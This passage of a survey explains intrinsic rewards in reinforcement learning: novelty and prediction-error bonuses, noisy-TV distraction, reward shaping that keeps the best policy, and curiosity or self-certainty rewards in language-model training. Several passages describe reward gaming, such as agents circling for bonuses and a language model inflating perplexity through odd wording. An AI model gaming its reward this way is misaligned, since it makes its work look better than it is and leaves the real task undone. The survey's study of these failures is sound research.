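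| PPO with a bonus for errors in predicting the next screen's features | 400 | |
| PPO with RND | 8,152 | |
| RND, best run | 17,500 | 24 |
| Average human | 4,753 | |

The figures for PPO and for RND on the fourth line are averages. RND was the first method to beat the average human score without demonstrations or access to the game's internal state. But it found no positive reward in Pitfall!, where people average 6,464 points, so it did not solve exploration in general.

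Burda and colleagues also explain why RND rarely finished the first level of Montezuma's Revenge. The level has four keys and six doors, and each key works once. The last room is behind two doors, so the player has to save two keys by leaving easier doors shut. Opening an easy door gives an immediate reward, and the novelty bonus for saving a key was too small to offset the loss of that reward. They conclude that RND handles short-term choices, such as whether to touch an object, but not plans that span a whole level.

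Later systems have surpassed these scores. In 2019 Adrien Ecoffet and colleagues introduced Go-Explore, which averaged more than 43,000 points on Montezuma's Revenge without game-specific knowledge. In 2020 DeepMind's Agent57 beat the standard human score on all 57 games in the usual Atari set. Researchers can still use the games to compare bonuses, but a good score is no longer evidence of unusual ability.

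### Play without a score

Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018), in *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning*, removed the score from 54 environments, 48 of them Atari games. They also hid the signal that a game had ended, because that signal can reveal the task. In Breakout, for example, an agent gets a high score just by staying alive.

Agents rewarded only for errors in predicting features scored better than random play in 75% of the Atari games with features learned by an inverse model, and in 70% with features from a fixed random network. In Breakout, the pattern of bricks gets more complicated as the agent removes them, so a curious agent keeps hitting bricks. Losing its last life would return it to the full wall, which it can predict well, so it learns to stay alive and can appear to value survival even though it is rewarded only for prediction errors.

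Burda and colleagues suggest that game designers already build games so that curiosity leads players onwards. Where designers haven't done so, curiosity can be worse than nothing, as it was in Atlantis and Ice Hockey. Li (2026), in *Online Reward-Punishment Learning from Fixed-Channel Perceptual Event Streams without Environment Rewards*, found that curiosity helped in one simple task and hurt in another, both with hidden scores. An agent with RND averaged 62 points at balancing a pole, compared with 9 for an agent with no reward at all. In a simulated taxi task, the RND agent averaged −1,283 and the agent without reward −772. The taxi task deducts ten points for every illegal pick-up or drop-off, so an agent loses many points by trying everything.

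### How fast a bonus fades

A novelty bonus is meant to shrink as states become familiar. The table compares the usual count bonus with one that shrinks in proportion to 1/*n*:

| Visits *n* | 1/√*n* | 1/*n* |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 100 | 0.1 | 0.01 |
| 10,000 | 0.01 | 0.0001 |

Bellemare and colleagues prove that, under their assumptions, the information gained from a screen is at most 1 divided by its pseudo-count. They combine this with Kolter and Ng's earlier proof that no bonus limited to a multiple of 1/*n*, where *n* is the visit count, can guarantee nearly optimal exploration in a world with countable states. An agent rewarded only for the information in its next observation therefore stops exploring too soon. Orseau and colleagues' ideal knowledge-seeker avoids the problem by planning for all its future information.

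A bonus can also fail to fade when it should. The theory of pseudo-counts requires the density model to learn more slowly over time, as *Count-Based Exploration with Neural Density Models* (2017) points out. Suppose instead that after each screen the model always moves a fixed fraction α of its probability to that screen. Then ρ′ = ρ + α(1 − ρ), and the formula for the pseudo-count becomes

$$\hat N = \rho\,\frac{1-\alpha}{\alpha}$$

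With a learning rate α of 1%, a screen that makes up a tenth of the agent's experience has a pseudo-count of about 9.9, whether the agent has seen it a thousand times or a million. Its bonus stays at 1/√9.9, or about 0.32. A learning rate chosen for other reasons can therefore determine whether the bonus fades.

RND has the opposite problem. According to *Self-supervised network distillation* (2023), its signal disappears over time because the predictor adapts so well, an effect the paper suggests calling generalization. Burda and colleagues had considered the extreme case, a predictor that copies the target perfectly on every possible screen, and found no sign of it in their test with digits. But the bonus becomes useless if it is too small in the places the agent hasn't reached, even if it hasn't vanished everywhere.

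A bonus's usefulness depends on how fast it fades compared with how fast the policy learns. Bellemare and colleagues note that their density model learned much faster than the agent's value function, so a screen could stop being novel before the agent had learned how to get back to it. When Burda and colleagues ran more copies of the game in parallel, they limited the predictor's training data so that the bonus would fade at the same rate as before. The policy then had more experience to learn from before the bonus faded, and scores rose, reaching an average of 10,070 with 1,024 copies.

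*Exploration by Random Distribution Distillation* (2025) tries to make the fading easier to analyse. Its target network gives random outputs, drawn from a normal distribution for each state. The error in the average of *n* draws is typically proportional to 1/√*n*, so it shrinks at the same rate as a count bonus. The analysis assumes that the outputs for different states are independent, which the paper acknowledges may not hold because similar states can have similar distributions.

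Another remedy is to renew the bonus periodically. DeepMind's Never Give Up agent, a predecessor of Agent57, combined a lifelong RND bonus with a second bonus for situations unlike any it had already met in the current game. The second bonus resets with every game, so it rewards the agent for first entering a room in each new game, even if the agent has seen that room in 10,000 earlier ones.

### Losing the way back

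Ecoffet and colleagues described another failure, which they called detachment. Suppose two long corridors lead from the start. An agent explores half of the left one, collecting the bonus, and then happens to wander into the right one. The unexplored half of the left corridor would still give a full bonus, but the half leading to it now gives almost none.

An agent with a neural network learns mostly from recent experience, which now comes from the right corridor. It may forget how to get back to where it stopped in the other corridor, and the bonus that first drew it there is gone. The agent can then run out of new places it can reach while half a corridor remains unexplored. A perfect planner would cross the familiar stretch to reach the unexplored part.

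Go-Explore deals with this by keeping an archive of the places the agent has reached and how it got there. It picks a place from the archive, returns there without exploring on the way, and then starts exploring. The 2019 version usually returned by reloading a saved game state, which isn't possible for a physical robot. A later version trained a policy to return to the chosen place.

### When the reward itself moves

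In *An information-theoretic perspective on intrinsic motivation in reinforcement learning* (2022), Aubret, Matignon and Hassas define an extrinsic reward as one that comes from a fixed function that doesn't depend on the agent's previous experience. A curiosity bonus almost always depends on that experience, so the same action in the same state can give a bonus of 1 today and 0.1 next week.

Standard learning algorithms assume that the rule for giving rewards doesn't change over time. An agent that first received a reward of 1 for entering a room gives a high value to the corridor outside. After 100 visits, the reward has dropped to 0.1, but the corridor's value falls only as the agent goes back and receives the smaller reward. Until then, the agent is acting on the room's old reward. Lintunen describes this as a partly hidden world, because the agent can't observe what determines how its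 reward will change.

In Burda and colleagues' large-scale study, the reward changed during training for two reasons. The forward model improved, as intended, and learned features changed what the model had to predict. Fixed random features remove the second cause, which may explain why they did almost as well as learned ones. Burda and colleagues also divided the reward by a running estimate of how much the returns varied, to keep it on a steady scale.

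Rescaling a novelty reward can hide failing exploration. Belikov considers a novelty score normalised within each batch of episodes. As the episodes become more alike, the normalisation magnifies the small differences that remain. Some episodes still receive more reward than others, and the size of the reward looks normal, even as the agent explores less and less.

In *Improving Intrinsic Exploration by Creating Stationary Objectives* (2023), Roger Creus Castanyer and colleagues proposed making the reward stationary by giving the agent the quantities that determine the bonus, such as its visit counts, as an extra input. The rule that a state visited *n* times gives a bonus of 1/√*n* stays the same as *n* changes. An agent that receives *n* can learn one value for the corridor when the room beyond has had one visit and another when it has had 100, and both stay correct.

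The bonus still shrinks, but the agent can now anticipate this and plan where to go next. However, the agent needs a larger input. A full table of counts works in a small grid, but an image-based agent needs a compressed substitute.

### Noisy televisions

The noise problem that Schmidhuber recognised in 1991 reappeared in tests on Montezuma's Revenge that used sticky actions, meaning that the game sometimes repeats the agent's last action instead of the one it has just chosen. Near a doorway, an extra step decides whether the agent stays in the room or enters the next one, and the agent can't know which will happen. The agent with a bonus for prediction errors ended up going back and forth between two rooms. It averaged 400 points, compared with 8,152 for RND. In Private Eye, where it behaved the same way, it averaged 33, compared with 8,666 for RND. The comparison is fairly clean because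 Burda and colleagues changed only what the agent predicted.

The features from an inverse model should protect against noise that the agent doesn't control, but they fail if the agent can trigger the noise, for example with a TV remote. If pressing a button changes the channel to a random picture, the picture helps the inverse model identify the action. The features therefore include the picture, which the forward model can't predict. *How to Stay Curious while Avoiding Noisy TVs using Aleatoric Uncertainty Estimation* (2021) cites an experiment in the large-scale study that demonstrated this weakness.

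RND can also be drawn to the television. *Beyond Surprise* (2023) tested it in a maze where the agent carried the television and could watch at any time. Watching gave the highest intrinsic reward of the situations measured. Each random picture is new, so the predictor must train on a great many before its error on new ones stays low. *Beyond Surprise* added a memory of past surprises and rewarded only surprises unlike those in the memory. The agent then watched less, and it was the only agent with a curiosity bonus to score higher than one without a bonus (0.9 against 0.85).

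Several fixes try to distinguish prediction error caused by randomness from error that more learning could reduce. If a pixel is 0 or 1 with equal probability, a well-trained model predicts 0.5, and its squared error is 0.25 every time.

| Method | Reward | Reward for the random pixel after training |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction error | Error | 0.25 |
| Aleatoric uncertainty | Error minus the model's estimate of how random the outcome is | 0.25 − 0.25 = 0 |
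| Disagreement | Variance among the predictions of several models | 0, because all predict 0.5 |
| γ-progress | Error of an older model minus error of the current one | 0.25 − 0.25 = 0 |

*How to Stay Curious* uses the second of these rewards. *Intrinsic Goals for Autonomous Agents* (2025), which studies exploration in a simulated zebrafish, implements the last two. For disagreement, it compares three models that start from different random weights. For γ-progress, the older model is a running average that moves 1% of the way toward the current model's weights at each update, so it trails the current model by roughly 100 updates.

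γ-progress is a cheap form of learning progress. Pathak and colleagues wrote in 2017 that nobody knew a computationally feasible way to measure learning progress, and it has since become a common repair. Li lists two recent examples that reward improvement in place of raw error, by Hou, An and Du in 2025 and by Bhaskara and Wang in 2026.

None of these methods can identify noise in advance. Three models will make different predictions about the random pixel until each has trained on enough examples of it. A model that estimates randomness can also misclassify a difficult pattern as random, and the agent will then stop exploring a pattern it could have learned with more training.

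### Settling on a controllable object

Because empowerment doesn't fade, an agent rewarded for control can settle on a single object. Suppose a switch has 16 settings and the agent can choose any of them directly. Operating the switch gives 4 bits of empowerment at every step, twice as much as an open cell with four moves. Belikov calls staying with such an object "camping on a toy" and compares it to the hold that computer games have on some people.

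An agent can also use other agents as toys. If one agent sends random symbols and another gives a predictable reply to each, the first fully controls what it hears next. With 16 symbols, this is again worth 4 bits per exchange. Two agents could take turns collecting this reward indefinitely without communicating anything useful.

Belikov doubts that a better reward can solve the problem from inside the agent. People stop playing games, he argues, because they run out of resources, so he proposes giving agents an energy level *e*. Every action uses energy and food restores it, but eating earns no direct reward. When energy is low, the agent's movements become weaker and less reliable:

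$$a_{\text{effective}} = m(e)\,a + \sigma(e)\,\varepsilon$$

Here *a* is the intended action, *m* scales it down, ε is random noise, and σ sets the amount of noise. One of his suggestions for σ is −ln(*e*/*e*<sub>max</sub>), up to a limit. This makes σ zero when the store is full, about 0.7 when it is half full, and about 2.3 when a tenth is left. An agent with little energy has less control over the switch, so its empowerment falls, and it has to find food to restore that empowerment.

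This is a research agenda, and Belikov reports no experiments. He proposes measuring how much time agents spend on toys, how much ground they cover, and the energy level at which they start to pursue prey. An agent might chase prey simply because prey is interesting, so he would compare these results with a version in which low energy has no effect on movement.

An earlier result suggests that energy limits would stop agents from camping permanently without producing much exploration. In *Complex behavior from intrinsic motivation to occupy future action-state path space*, Ramírez-Ruiz, Grytskyy and colleagues (2024) tested an empowerment-seeking agent that looked five steps ahead and had a limited energy store, in a world of four rooms. It stayed in the middle of a room, where it could reach the most places, and repeatedly went to the food when its energy ran low, then returned. Belikov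 expects a cycle of foraging, playing and returning to base. This isn't a direct test of his prediction, because his agents would lose control gradually, whereas these died when their energy ran out. But hunger gives an agent a reason to leave its toy only for as long as it takes to eat, unless something moves the food or disturbs the toy.

### Whether a die can be interesting for ever

Belikov extends the camping problem to information gain with a fair die, which gives about 2.6 bits at every throw. His calculation is correct only if someone throws the die again before every look. If someone threw it once and left it under a cup, the first look would give about 2.6 bits and later looks would give none, because the agent would already know which face was up.

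The odds of the die, by contrast, don't change from one throw to the next. After 600 throws, an agent has seen each face about 100 times, so by the bound from Bellemare and colleagues, another throw can teach it at most about 0.01 nats about the odds. After 60,000 throws, the limit is about 0.0001 nats. An agent rewarded for learning the odds therefore gets less and less reward from throwing the die.

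### Rewards meant to persist

Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues wanted a motivation that would outlast learning. They argue that rewards for novelty, surprise or compression depend on what the agent has experienced, and they propose a reward that holds "regardless of experience". Their agent tries to occupy as many future paths of actions and states as possible. Its return is

$$R = -\sum_t \gamma^t \ln\left(\pi(a_t \mid s_t)^{\alpha}\; p(s_{t+1} \mid s_t, a_t)^{\beta}\right)$$

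The first factor, π, is the probability that the agent chooses its action, and the second, *p*, is the probability of the state that follows. Unlikely actions and unlikely outcomes both increase the return. On average, this equals a per-step reward of α times the entropy of the agent's actions plus β times the entropy of their outcomes.

With α = 1 and β = 0, an agent that chooses evenly among nine moves receives a reward of ln 9, or about 2.2, at every step. The reward is the same on the agent's millionth visit to a cell as on its first. Once dead, the agent has only one action available forever and receives zero reward, so it has a reason to eat even though food itself gives no reward.

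In the four rooms, this agent stored energy, visited all the rooms in the long run and went straight to food when it was nearly starving. An agent rewarded for food spent most of its time beside one food source. In another world, a mouse had to lure a cat around an obstacle to reach food. The path-occupying mouse led the cat clockwise and anticlockwise about equally often, while a mouse rewarded only for staying alive went clockwise about 90% of the time. The researchers had calculated the best policies exactly, so neither mouse had anything left to learn, and the variety can't have been left over from training.

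A reward that doesn't fade also continues for noise. In the experiment, one room moved the agent to a random neighbouring cell whatever it did. With β above zero, the agent was rewarded for these random outcomes at every visit, and its attraction to the room grew with β. Agents that gave more weight to the distant future spent less time there, because they couldn't reliably reach food from a room they didn't control. Long-term planning offset the attraction because the noise was dangerous, so a harmless source of noise beside the food, such as a television, would be a harder test.

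The agent also doesn't seek information. In a large open space without obstacles or hunger, its best policy is to wander at random. It stays active, as a curious animal does, but a designer who wants it to map a building would have to add an incentive to visit rooms it hasn't seen.

### When fading is a defect

A designer wants the bonus to fade when the world stays the same and exploration is a means of learning a task. A leftover bonus can then lead the agent to take needless risks. Burda and colleagues noticed that RND agents, after collecting all the points they could reliably get, began jumping back and forth over a moving skull and stepping on and off disappearing bridges. The agents had seen these situations less often than safe ones, probably because surviving them is difficult, so the situations still produced a small bonus.

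Fading becomes a defect when the bonus runs out before the agent has learned to use what it found, as in detachment, or when the world changes afterwards. If someone rebuilds a room that an agent has visited 10,000 times, a bonus based on the old visit count gives the agent almost no reason to look again. A bonus based on prediction error rises again if the rebuilt room looks or behaves differently, but only once the agent goes in. Singh and colleagues' simulated bird checked its empty corridors again because its reward depended on the time since its last visit, which suits a world where food moves.

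A designer therefore can't judge from the size of the bonus alone whether exploration is complete or has failed. In Montezuma's Revenge, for example, the bonus may be near zero when the agent has found all 24 rooms or when it has found only 15.

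## Combining intrinsic reward with a task without changing the task

When a curious agent also has a task, designers usually add the two rewards:

$$r = r_{\text{task}} + \lambda\, r_{\text{int}}$$

The weight λ sets how much the intrinsic reward counts. *Reward Models in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Yu, Wan and colleagues, 2025) gives a version with weights of λ and 1 − λ, so raising one weight lowers the other. In both versions the agent maximises the total, and the policy with the highest total may be bad for the task. This can happen even though neither reward weakens the other in the way that payment seems to weaken people's interest in an activity.

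### When circling beats finishing

Suppose an agent stands beside a fountain whose spray is different every time. The agent earns an intrinsic reward of 1 for each step it takes around the fountain. It could instead walk to a goal, which takes three steps and earns no intrinsic reward. Reaching the goal gives a task reward of 10 and ends the episode.

Finishing is worth 10γ², and circling for ever is worth λ/(1 − γ).

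| Discount factor γ | Return from finishing | Return from circling | Circling wins if λ is above |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2.5 | 2λ | 1.25 |
| 0.9 | 8.1 | 10λ | 0.81 |
| 0.99 | 9.8 | 100λ | 0.098 |

An agent that gives more weight to future reward is easier to distract, because the fountain keeps giving reward indefinitely, while the goal gives it only once. A designer who raises γ so that the agent can plan further ahead may therefore also have to lower λ. A bonus that shrinks over time will eventually stop distracting the agent, unless the noise problem keeps the bonus high.

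In *BAMDP Shaping*, Lidayan, Dennis and Russell (2024) used a world of eight states to show how a curiosity bonus can distract an agent from its task. A randomly flickering television was near the start, and the only task reward was at the far end. With a discount factor of 0.95 and a curiosity weight of 4 or more, the agent reliably learned to watch the television and collected almost no task reward.

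### Potential-based shaping

The problem is older than deep curiosity bonuses. *Potential-Based Intrinsic Motivation* (Forbes, Villalobos-Arias et al., 2024) describes a bicycle-riding agent from 1998 that was rewarded for moving towards a goal. It rode in small circles, collecting the reward on each lap without reaching the goal. A football robot rewarded for touching the ball stood next to it and vibrated so that it touched the ball repeatedly.

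Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, found a form of extra reward that can't cause this. The designer gives every state *s* a number Φ(*s*), called its potential. A move from *s* to *s′* then earns

$$F(s,s') = \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

To see why this preserves the best policy, add up the extra rewards along any path, with the usual discount:

$$\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t\left[\gamma\,\Phi(s_{t+1})-\Phi(s_t)\right] = -\Phi(s_0)$$

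Each potential after the first appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, at the same discount, so only the first remains. This requires a bounded potential and γ below 1, so that the last term shrinks to zero as the sum gets longer. The total then depends only on where the agent starts, not on its actions. The value of every action available in a state therefore falls by the same amount, Φ(*s*), and the best action doesn't change.

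Suppose the cells around the fountain have a potential of 5, all other cells have 0, and γ is 0.9. An agent that walks up to the fountain gains 0.9 × 5 = 4.5. If it leaves on the next step, it loses 5, which is worth 4.5 after the discount. If it stays forever, it loses 0.5 at every step, and these losses also add up to 4.5 after the discount.

Ng and colleagues also proved that any other form of added reward can change which policy is best in some environment, unless the designer knows more about the environment. Their proof covers tasks that never end or that end in one fixed state. If an episode can end in many different states, the added rewards leave a term that depends on the final state, which the agent can influence. Marek Grzes showed in 2017 that setting the potential to zero at the end of the episode fixes this.

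### Why curiosity bonuses don't fit

The theorem requires a potential that depends only on the state. Curiosity bonuses also depend on what the agent has already seen and learned, so they can't be written as a function of a single transition.

Sam Devlin and Daniel Kudenko extended the theorem in 2012 to potentials that change over time, but a designer still had to find a potential that produced the desired bonus. In 2015 Anna Harutyunyan and colleagues proposed a way to convert ordinary reward functions into such potentials automatically. Paniz Behboudian and colleagues later proved that this conversion protects only the first action of an episode. Their alternative, policy-invariant explicit shaping (PIES), preserves the best policy by multiplying the bonus by a number that falls steadily to zero during training.

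### Taking the bonus back

Forbes, Gupta and colleagues (2024), in *Potential-Based Reward Shaping For Intrinsic Motivation*, convert a bonus in a way that works like a loan. The agent receives its intrinsic rewards as usual until the last step of the episode, when it pays them all back with interest. For an episode of *N* steps, numbered from 0, the converted reward is

$$F'_t = \begin{cases} F_t & t < N-1 \\[4pt] -\displaystyle\sum_{n=0}^{N-2}\gamma^{\,n-(N-1)}F_n & t = N-1\end{cases}$$

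With a discount factor γ of 0.9, an agent that collects a bonus of 1 on each of three steps receives a penalty of about 3.72 on the fourth. Discounted to the start, the bonuses and the penalty are both worth 2.71, so they cancel. At any point during the episode, the intrinsic return still to come is minus the sum of the bonuses already collected, each divided by γ once for every step since the agent collected it. The agent can no longer change this return because those bonuses are in the past.

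The proof assumes that episodes end and that the bonus for a step doesn't depend on later actions. Count bonuses, the Intrinsic Curiosity Module and Random Network Distillation (RND) satisfy the second assumption, but empowerment does not, because it depends on what the agent could do next.

A perfect planner would see at once that the bonus totals zero. The method helps only because a learner takes a long time to connect the final deduction, which cancels the bonuses, with its earlier actions. As a side effect, the agent may learn that whatever it sees late in an episode is bad, which discourages it from going far. A normalised version therefore first subtracts the average bonus from each reward.

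Forbes and colleagues tested both versions in DoorKey, a grid world where the agent has to pick up a key, unlock a door and reach a goal within 640 steps. The table gives the average number of steps per episode after training and, in brackets, the number of training steps needed to reach that average.

| Reward | Bonus weight 0.005 | Bonus weight 0.02 | Bonus weight 0.025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task only | 35.9 (2.95 million) | Failed | Failed |
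| Task and plain bonus | 37.3 (1.46 million) | 60.5 (2.88 million) | 62.0 (6.07 million) |
| Converted bonus | 37.1 (2.29 million) | Failed | Failed |
| Converted and normalised | 36.4 (1.67 million) | 51.8 (1.67 million) | 51.2 (1.26 million) |

The first column used a discount factor of 0.99, while the others used 0.995. The lower value probably made the task harder to learn, which would explain why the agent without a bonus failed in the first column. With the smallest weight, the agent without a bonus learned the best final policy, and the agent with the plain bonus learned fastest. The researchers suggest that in easy settings the agent learns too early that the converted bonus is worthless.

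In a small cliff-walking task, an agent with plain RND never reached the goal, while one with the normalised conversion did as well as an agent with no bonus. On a cliff 50 cells long, none of the agents learned a stable route.

*Potential-Based Intrinsic Motivation* describes Generalized Reward Matching, a method that can subtract each bonus from the agent's reward at any later time, as long as it subtracts the full amount. Forbes and colleagues prove that every potential-based reward can be written in this form.

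### Failure and repair in Montezuma's Revenge

Forbes, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Action-Dependent Optimality-Preserving Reward Shaping*, tried these methods with RND on Montezuma's Revenge, and none beat plain RND. The loan method never scored a point. An episode can last 4,500 steps, and at a discount factor of 0.99, a bonus subtracted that many steps later becomes a penalty more than 10<sup>19</sup> times as large. After penalties of this size, the agent stood still. Subtracting each bonus after a single step worked better but still fell significantly short of RND. PIES did well at first, then got worse as its bonus approached zero halfway through training, and never recovered.

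Their new method, ADOPS, doesn't force the intrinsic return to be the same for every action. It changes a bonus only if the bonus would reverse the agent's preference between an action and its current policy. The agent estimates task return and intrinsic return separately. Let $V_E$ and $V_I$ be the returns it expects from its current policy, and $Q_E$ and $Q_I$ the returns if it first takes a particular action. ADOPS computes the gap between the totals and adds a correction to the bonus:

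$$\Omega = (V_E + V_I) - (Q_E + Q_I) \qquad F_2 = \begin{cases}\min(0,\ \Omega-\epsilon) & \text{if } Q_E < V_E\\ \max(0,\ \Omega) & \text{if } Q_E \ge V_E\end{cases}$$

where ε is a tiny positive number. Suppose the current policy promises 10 points of task return and 2 of intrinsic return. Another action promises 9 and 5. It is worse for the task but better in total, by 14 to 12, so ADOPS lowers its bonus by slightly more than 2. If the action promised only 2.5 of intrinsic return, its total would be 11.5 and ADOPS would leave the bonus alone.

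This works without fixed episodes, and the bonus may depend on later actions. But the proof uses exact values, which a real agent has to estimate. It also assumes that the learner never settles on a policy if changing its action in one state would give a clearly better one.

Estimates are poor early in training, so the researchers also tested a version that phases in the correction. Over 20 runs each, this version beat plain RND (p = 0.038), and every version beat PIES. The comparison with RND may overstate the new method's advantage, because RND used its original weight of 1 throughout. Halving the starting weight made the phased version learn faster, so a smaller weight might have improved RND too.

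### Knowledge as part of the state

Lidayan and colleagues instead define the state as the agent's physical situation together with its whole history *h* of observations, actions and rewards. A curiosity bonus is then an ordinary function of the state, because the history determines what the agent has learned. The value of a state has two parts. The value of opportunity is what the physical situation would be worth to an agent that had learned nothing, and the value of information is what the history adds. Watching random pictures lengthens the history but adds no value if the pictures don't help the agent earn task reward.

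The potential can now depend on knowledge:

$$F(h_t) = \gamma\,\phi(h_t) - \phi(h_{t-1})$$

Lidayan and colleagues prove that rewards of this form, and no others, always preserve the best learning algorithm. The best algorithm is the one that earns the most task reward while it learns, averaged over the worlds the agent might be in and weighted by their initial probabilities. This result suits meta-learning, where an outer process searches for a good learner.

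For an ordinary agent, which has to search for a good policy, the potential must also be bounded and never fall. The number of different places visited in a finite world meets both conditions. Such a potential eventually levels off, after which no policy can gain more than a tiny amount of intrinsic reward in an episode. Any policy that maximises the sum of task and intrinsic reward is then nearly optimal for the task. The proof assumes episodes of equal length, so if one ends early, the agent must receive the remaining shaping rewards at once.

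This also avoids taking back the intrinsic reward at the end of the episode. Lidayan and colleagues object to the method that does so because what an agent learns in one episode is still useful in the next. Prediction error doesn't qualify, since it can rise as well as fall, but a designer could reward the best accuracy the agent's model has reached so far on a fixed set of examples. In the eight-state world, a form of curiosity converted along these lines helped the agent find the task reward sooner, without getting stuck at the television.

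They also tested Mountain Car, in which a weak car must first back up one slope to gain enough speed for the other. The task deducts a point per step until the car reaches the flag. The results come from 10 runs of each kind:

| Extra reward | Result |
|---|---|
| Distance from the valley floor | The car avoided the flag to keep collecting the extra reward |
| Potential equal to the current distance | The best policy stayed the same, but learning did not improve |
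| Potential equal to the greatest distance so far | The car learned to reach the flag sooner |

The second reward probably failed because it penalised the car for rolling back, which the car has to do to build up speed. The third reward's potential doesn't drop when the car rolls back.

### Adjusting the weight

Other researchers keep the weighted sum and change the weight during training, as the evolved reward schedules did. Chen, Hong and colleagues (2022), in *Redeeming Intrinsic Rewards via Constrained Optimization*, state the aim as a constraint:

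$$\max_{\pi}\ J_{\text{task}+\text{int}}(\pi)\quad\text{subject to}\quad J_{\text{task}}(\pi)=\max_{\pi'}J_{\text{task}}(\pi')$$

Among the policies with the highest expected task return, the agent should pick the one with the most intrinsic reward. Nobody knows the best possible task return in advance, so the EIPO algorithm trains a second policy on task reward alone and uses its return as the standard. The main policy maximises $(1+\alpha)\,r_{\text{task}} + r_{\text{int}}$, where α rises when this policy earns less task reward than the task-only policy and falls when it earns more.

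EIPO would preserve the best policy if it solved the constrained problem exactly. In practice, it compares the curious policy with the best task policy found so far, which may be poor, and its estimates assume that the two policies behave similarly.

Chen and colleagues tested EIPO on 61 Atari games, with at least five runs per game, and estimated the probability that one method scores higher than another across the games. This probability was 0.49 for RND against an agent with no bonus, so adding the curiosity bonus did not help overall. For EIPO with RND, it was 0.65 against the agent with no bonus and 0.59 against an agent whose bonus shrank on a fixed schedule.

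EIPO's gain came mostly from games where curiosity harms performance. In games where RND already helped, EIPO averaged a normalised score of 436 and RND with rescaled task rewards averaged 427, a negligible difference given how widely scores varied. EIPO's advantage was also less consistent when the Intrinsic Curiosity Module replaced RND.

A single weight on the intrinsic reward can't encourage exploration in one room and discourage it in another. Nguyen and Nguyen (2026), in *Adaptive Correlation-Weighted Intrinsic Rewards for Reinforcement Learning*, train a small network to choose a weight between 0.1 and 2 for each state. The network learns to make the weighted intrinsic reward correlate with the task reward that follows, so the intrinsic reward counts for more in states that tend to lead to success.

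They compared this with five fixed weights and with no bonus in five grid worlds, using five random seeds. They report faster and steadier learning in four of the worlds, but give the returns only as curves. In the fifth, a large empty room, the method had no clear advantage. Until the agent finds the goal, the task reward is zero and nothing can correlate with it, so the method can't guide exploration when the agent most needs it. There is also no proof that the final policy is best for the task.

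### What a guarantee leaves open

When its assumptions hold, a policy-preserving method guarantees that the best policy under the combined reward is also the best, or nearly the best, for the task, but not that the agent will find it. In DoorKey, the unnormalised conversion left the best policy unchanged at every weight, yet at the two higher weights the agent used about 635 of its 640 steps.

Preserving the best learning algorithm is different from preserving the best policy, because the best learner may reasonably stop before it finds that policy. Lidayan and colleagues give the example of a caterpillar on a weed, with a 10% chance that a neighbouring bush has better food. If future rewards are heavily discounted, staying on the weed is best on average, so the best learner stays there even when the bush is in fact better.

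The guarantees provide even less assurance about how the agent behaves while it is learning. Wiewiora proved in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* that an agent with potential-based rewards makes the same updates as one without them whose initial value estimates include the potential. The potential is therefore like an initial guess about which states are good, and the agent acts on that guess until experience corrects it. If a designer gives a high potential to unexplored ground and some of it lies beyond a cliff edge, a simulated robot will fall a few times and then learn to stay away, but a real robot may break on the first fall, even though the best policy never goes near the edge.

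## Intrinsic rewards in training language models, 2024 to 2026

Most of the agents described so far began with no knowledge of their world and chose among a few moves, whereas a language model begins with what it has learned from an enormous amount of text. Its actions are tokens (words or pieces of words) or calls to tools such as a search engine. *Sampling Is Not Curiosity* (Amayuelas, Piękos and colleagues, 2026) points out that a language model may also have to choose what to predict. A robot can predict its next camera image, but an agent told to investigate a new material has nothing so obvious to predict.

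A language model can also easily write the same proof in ten different wordings, and a novelty measure that compares only the words will count them as ten new proofs.

Researchers use intrinsic rewards with language models in three main ways. Some add a curiosity bonus to training on problems with checkable answers. Others train without checkable answers and reward the model for its confidence or for agreement among its samples. Still others use a language model to judge what another agent should try.

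### Bonuses for unlikely answers

Developers now commonly train language models to reason by having them write several answers to a problem in mathematics or programming, while a program rewards the correct ones. A curiosity bonus gives the model a reason to keep trying unusual answers. Curiosity-Driven Exploration (CDE), a 2025 method by Runpeng Dai and colleagues, bases its bonus on perplexity, which measures how unlikely the model was to write a given answer:

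$$\text{PPL}(y) = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\ln \pi(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})\right)$$

Here *x* is the problem, *y* is an answer of *T* tokens, and π is the probability that the model gave each token. The perplexity is 2 if every token had a probability of 1/2, and rises to 10, with a larger bonus, if every token had a probability of 1/10.

A model could raise its perplexity by wording a routine solution oddly. The reward for correct answers limits this, because odd wording often leads to mistakes, but a correct answer earns the same reward whether its method is new or only its phrasing. Amayuelas and colleagues also object that the bonus depends only on the model's own output, so it doesn't reward the model for finding out anything about the world.

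### Confidence as the only reward

Zhao, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Reason without External Rewards*, trained models on mathematics problems without using the correct answers. Their method, Intuitor, works as follows:

1. The model writes seven answers to a problem.
2. Intuitor scores each answer by its self-certainty, which is high when the model concentrates its probability on a few possible next tokens.
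3. It subtracts the average score of the seven answers from each score and divides by their standard deviation.
4. Training makes answers with above-average scores more likely and the others less likely, with a penalty for moving too far from the original model.

The formula for self-certainty is

$$u = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} D_{\mathrm{KL}}\left(U \,\Vert\, p_t\right)$$

where $p_t$ is the model's set of probabilities for token *t*, *U* gives every token in the vocabulary the same probability, and $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between them. With a vocabulary of only four tokens, the divergence would be 0 for an even spread, 0.43 if one token had 70% and the others 10% each, and 2.08 if one had 97% and the others 1% each. Nothing in the formula depends on whether the answer is right. Because step 3 compares answers only with one another, a wrong answer can become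 more likely even when all seven are wrong.

Steps 3 and 4 come from GRPO, a standard algorithm that normally scores answers by correctness. Zhao and colleagues compared the two kinds of score and a third that rewards agreement with the most common answer. They trained Qwen2.5-3B, an open model with three billion parameters, on 7,500 problems from the MATH dataset. The table shows accuracy in per cent on two mathematics tests (MATH500 and GSM8K) and two programming tests (LiveCodeBench and CRUXEval).

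| Reward in training | MATH500 | GSM8K | LiveCodeBench | CRUXEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No further training | 54.4 | 67.3 | 9.3 | 23.6 |
| Correct answers | 63.6 | 82.6 | 8.5 | 34.1 |
| Most common answer | 63.6 | 82.0 | 8.6 | 29.9 |
| Self-certainty | 61.2 | 79.2 | 15.3 | 41.6 |

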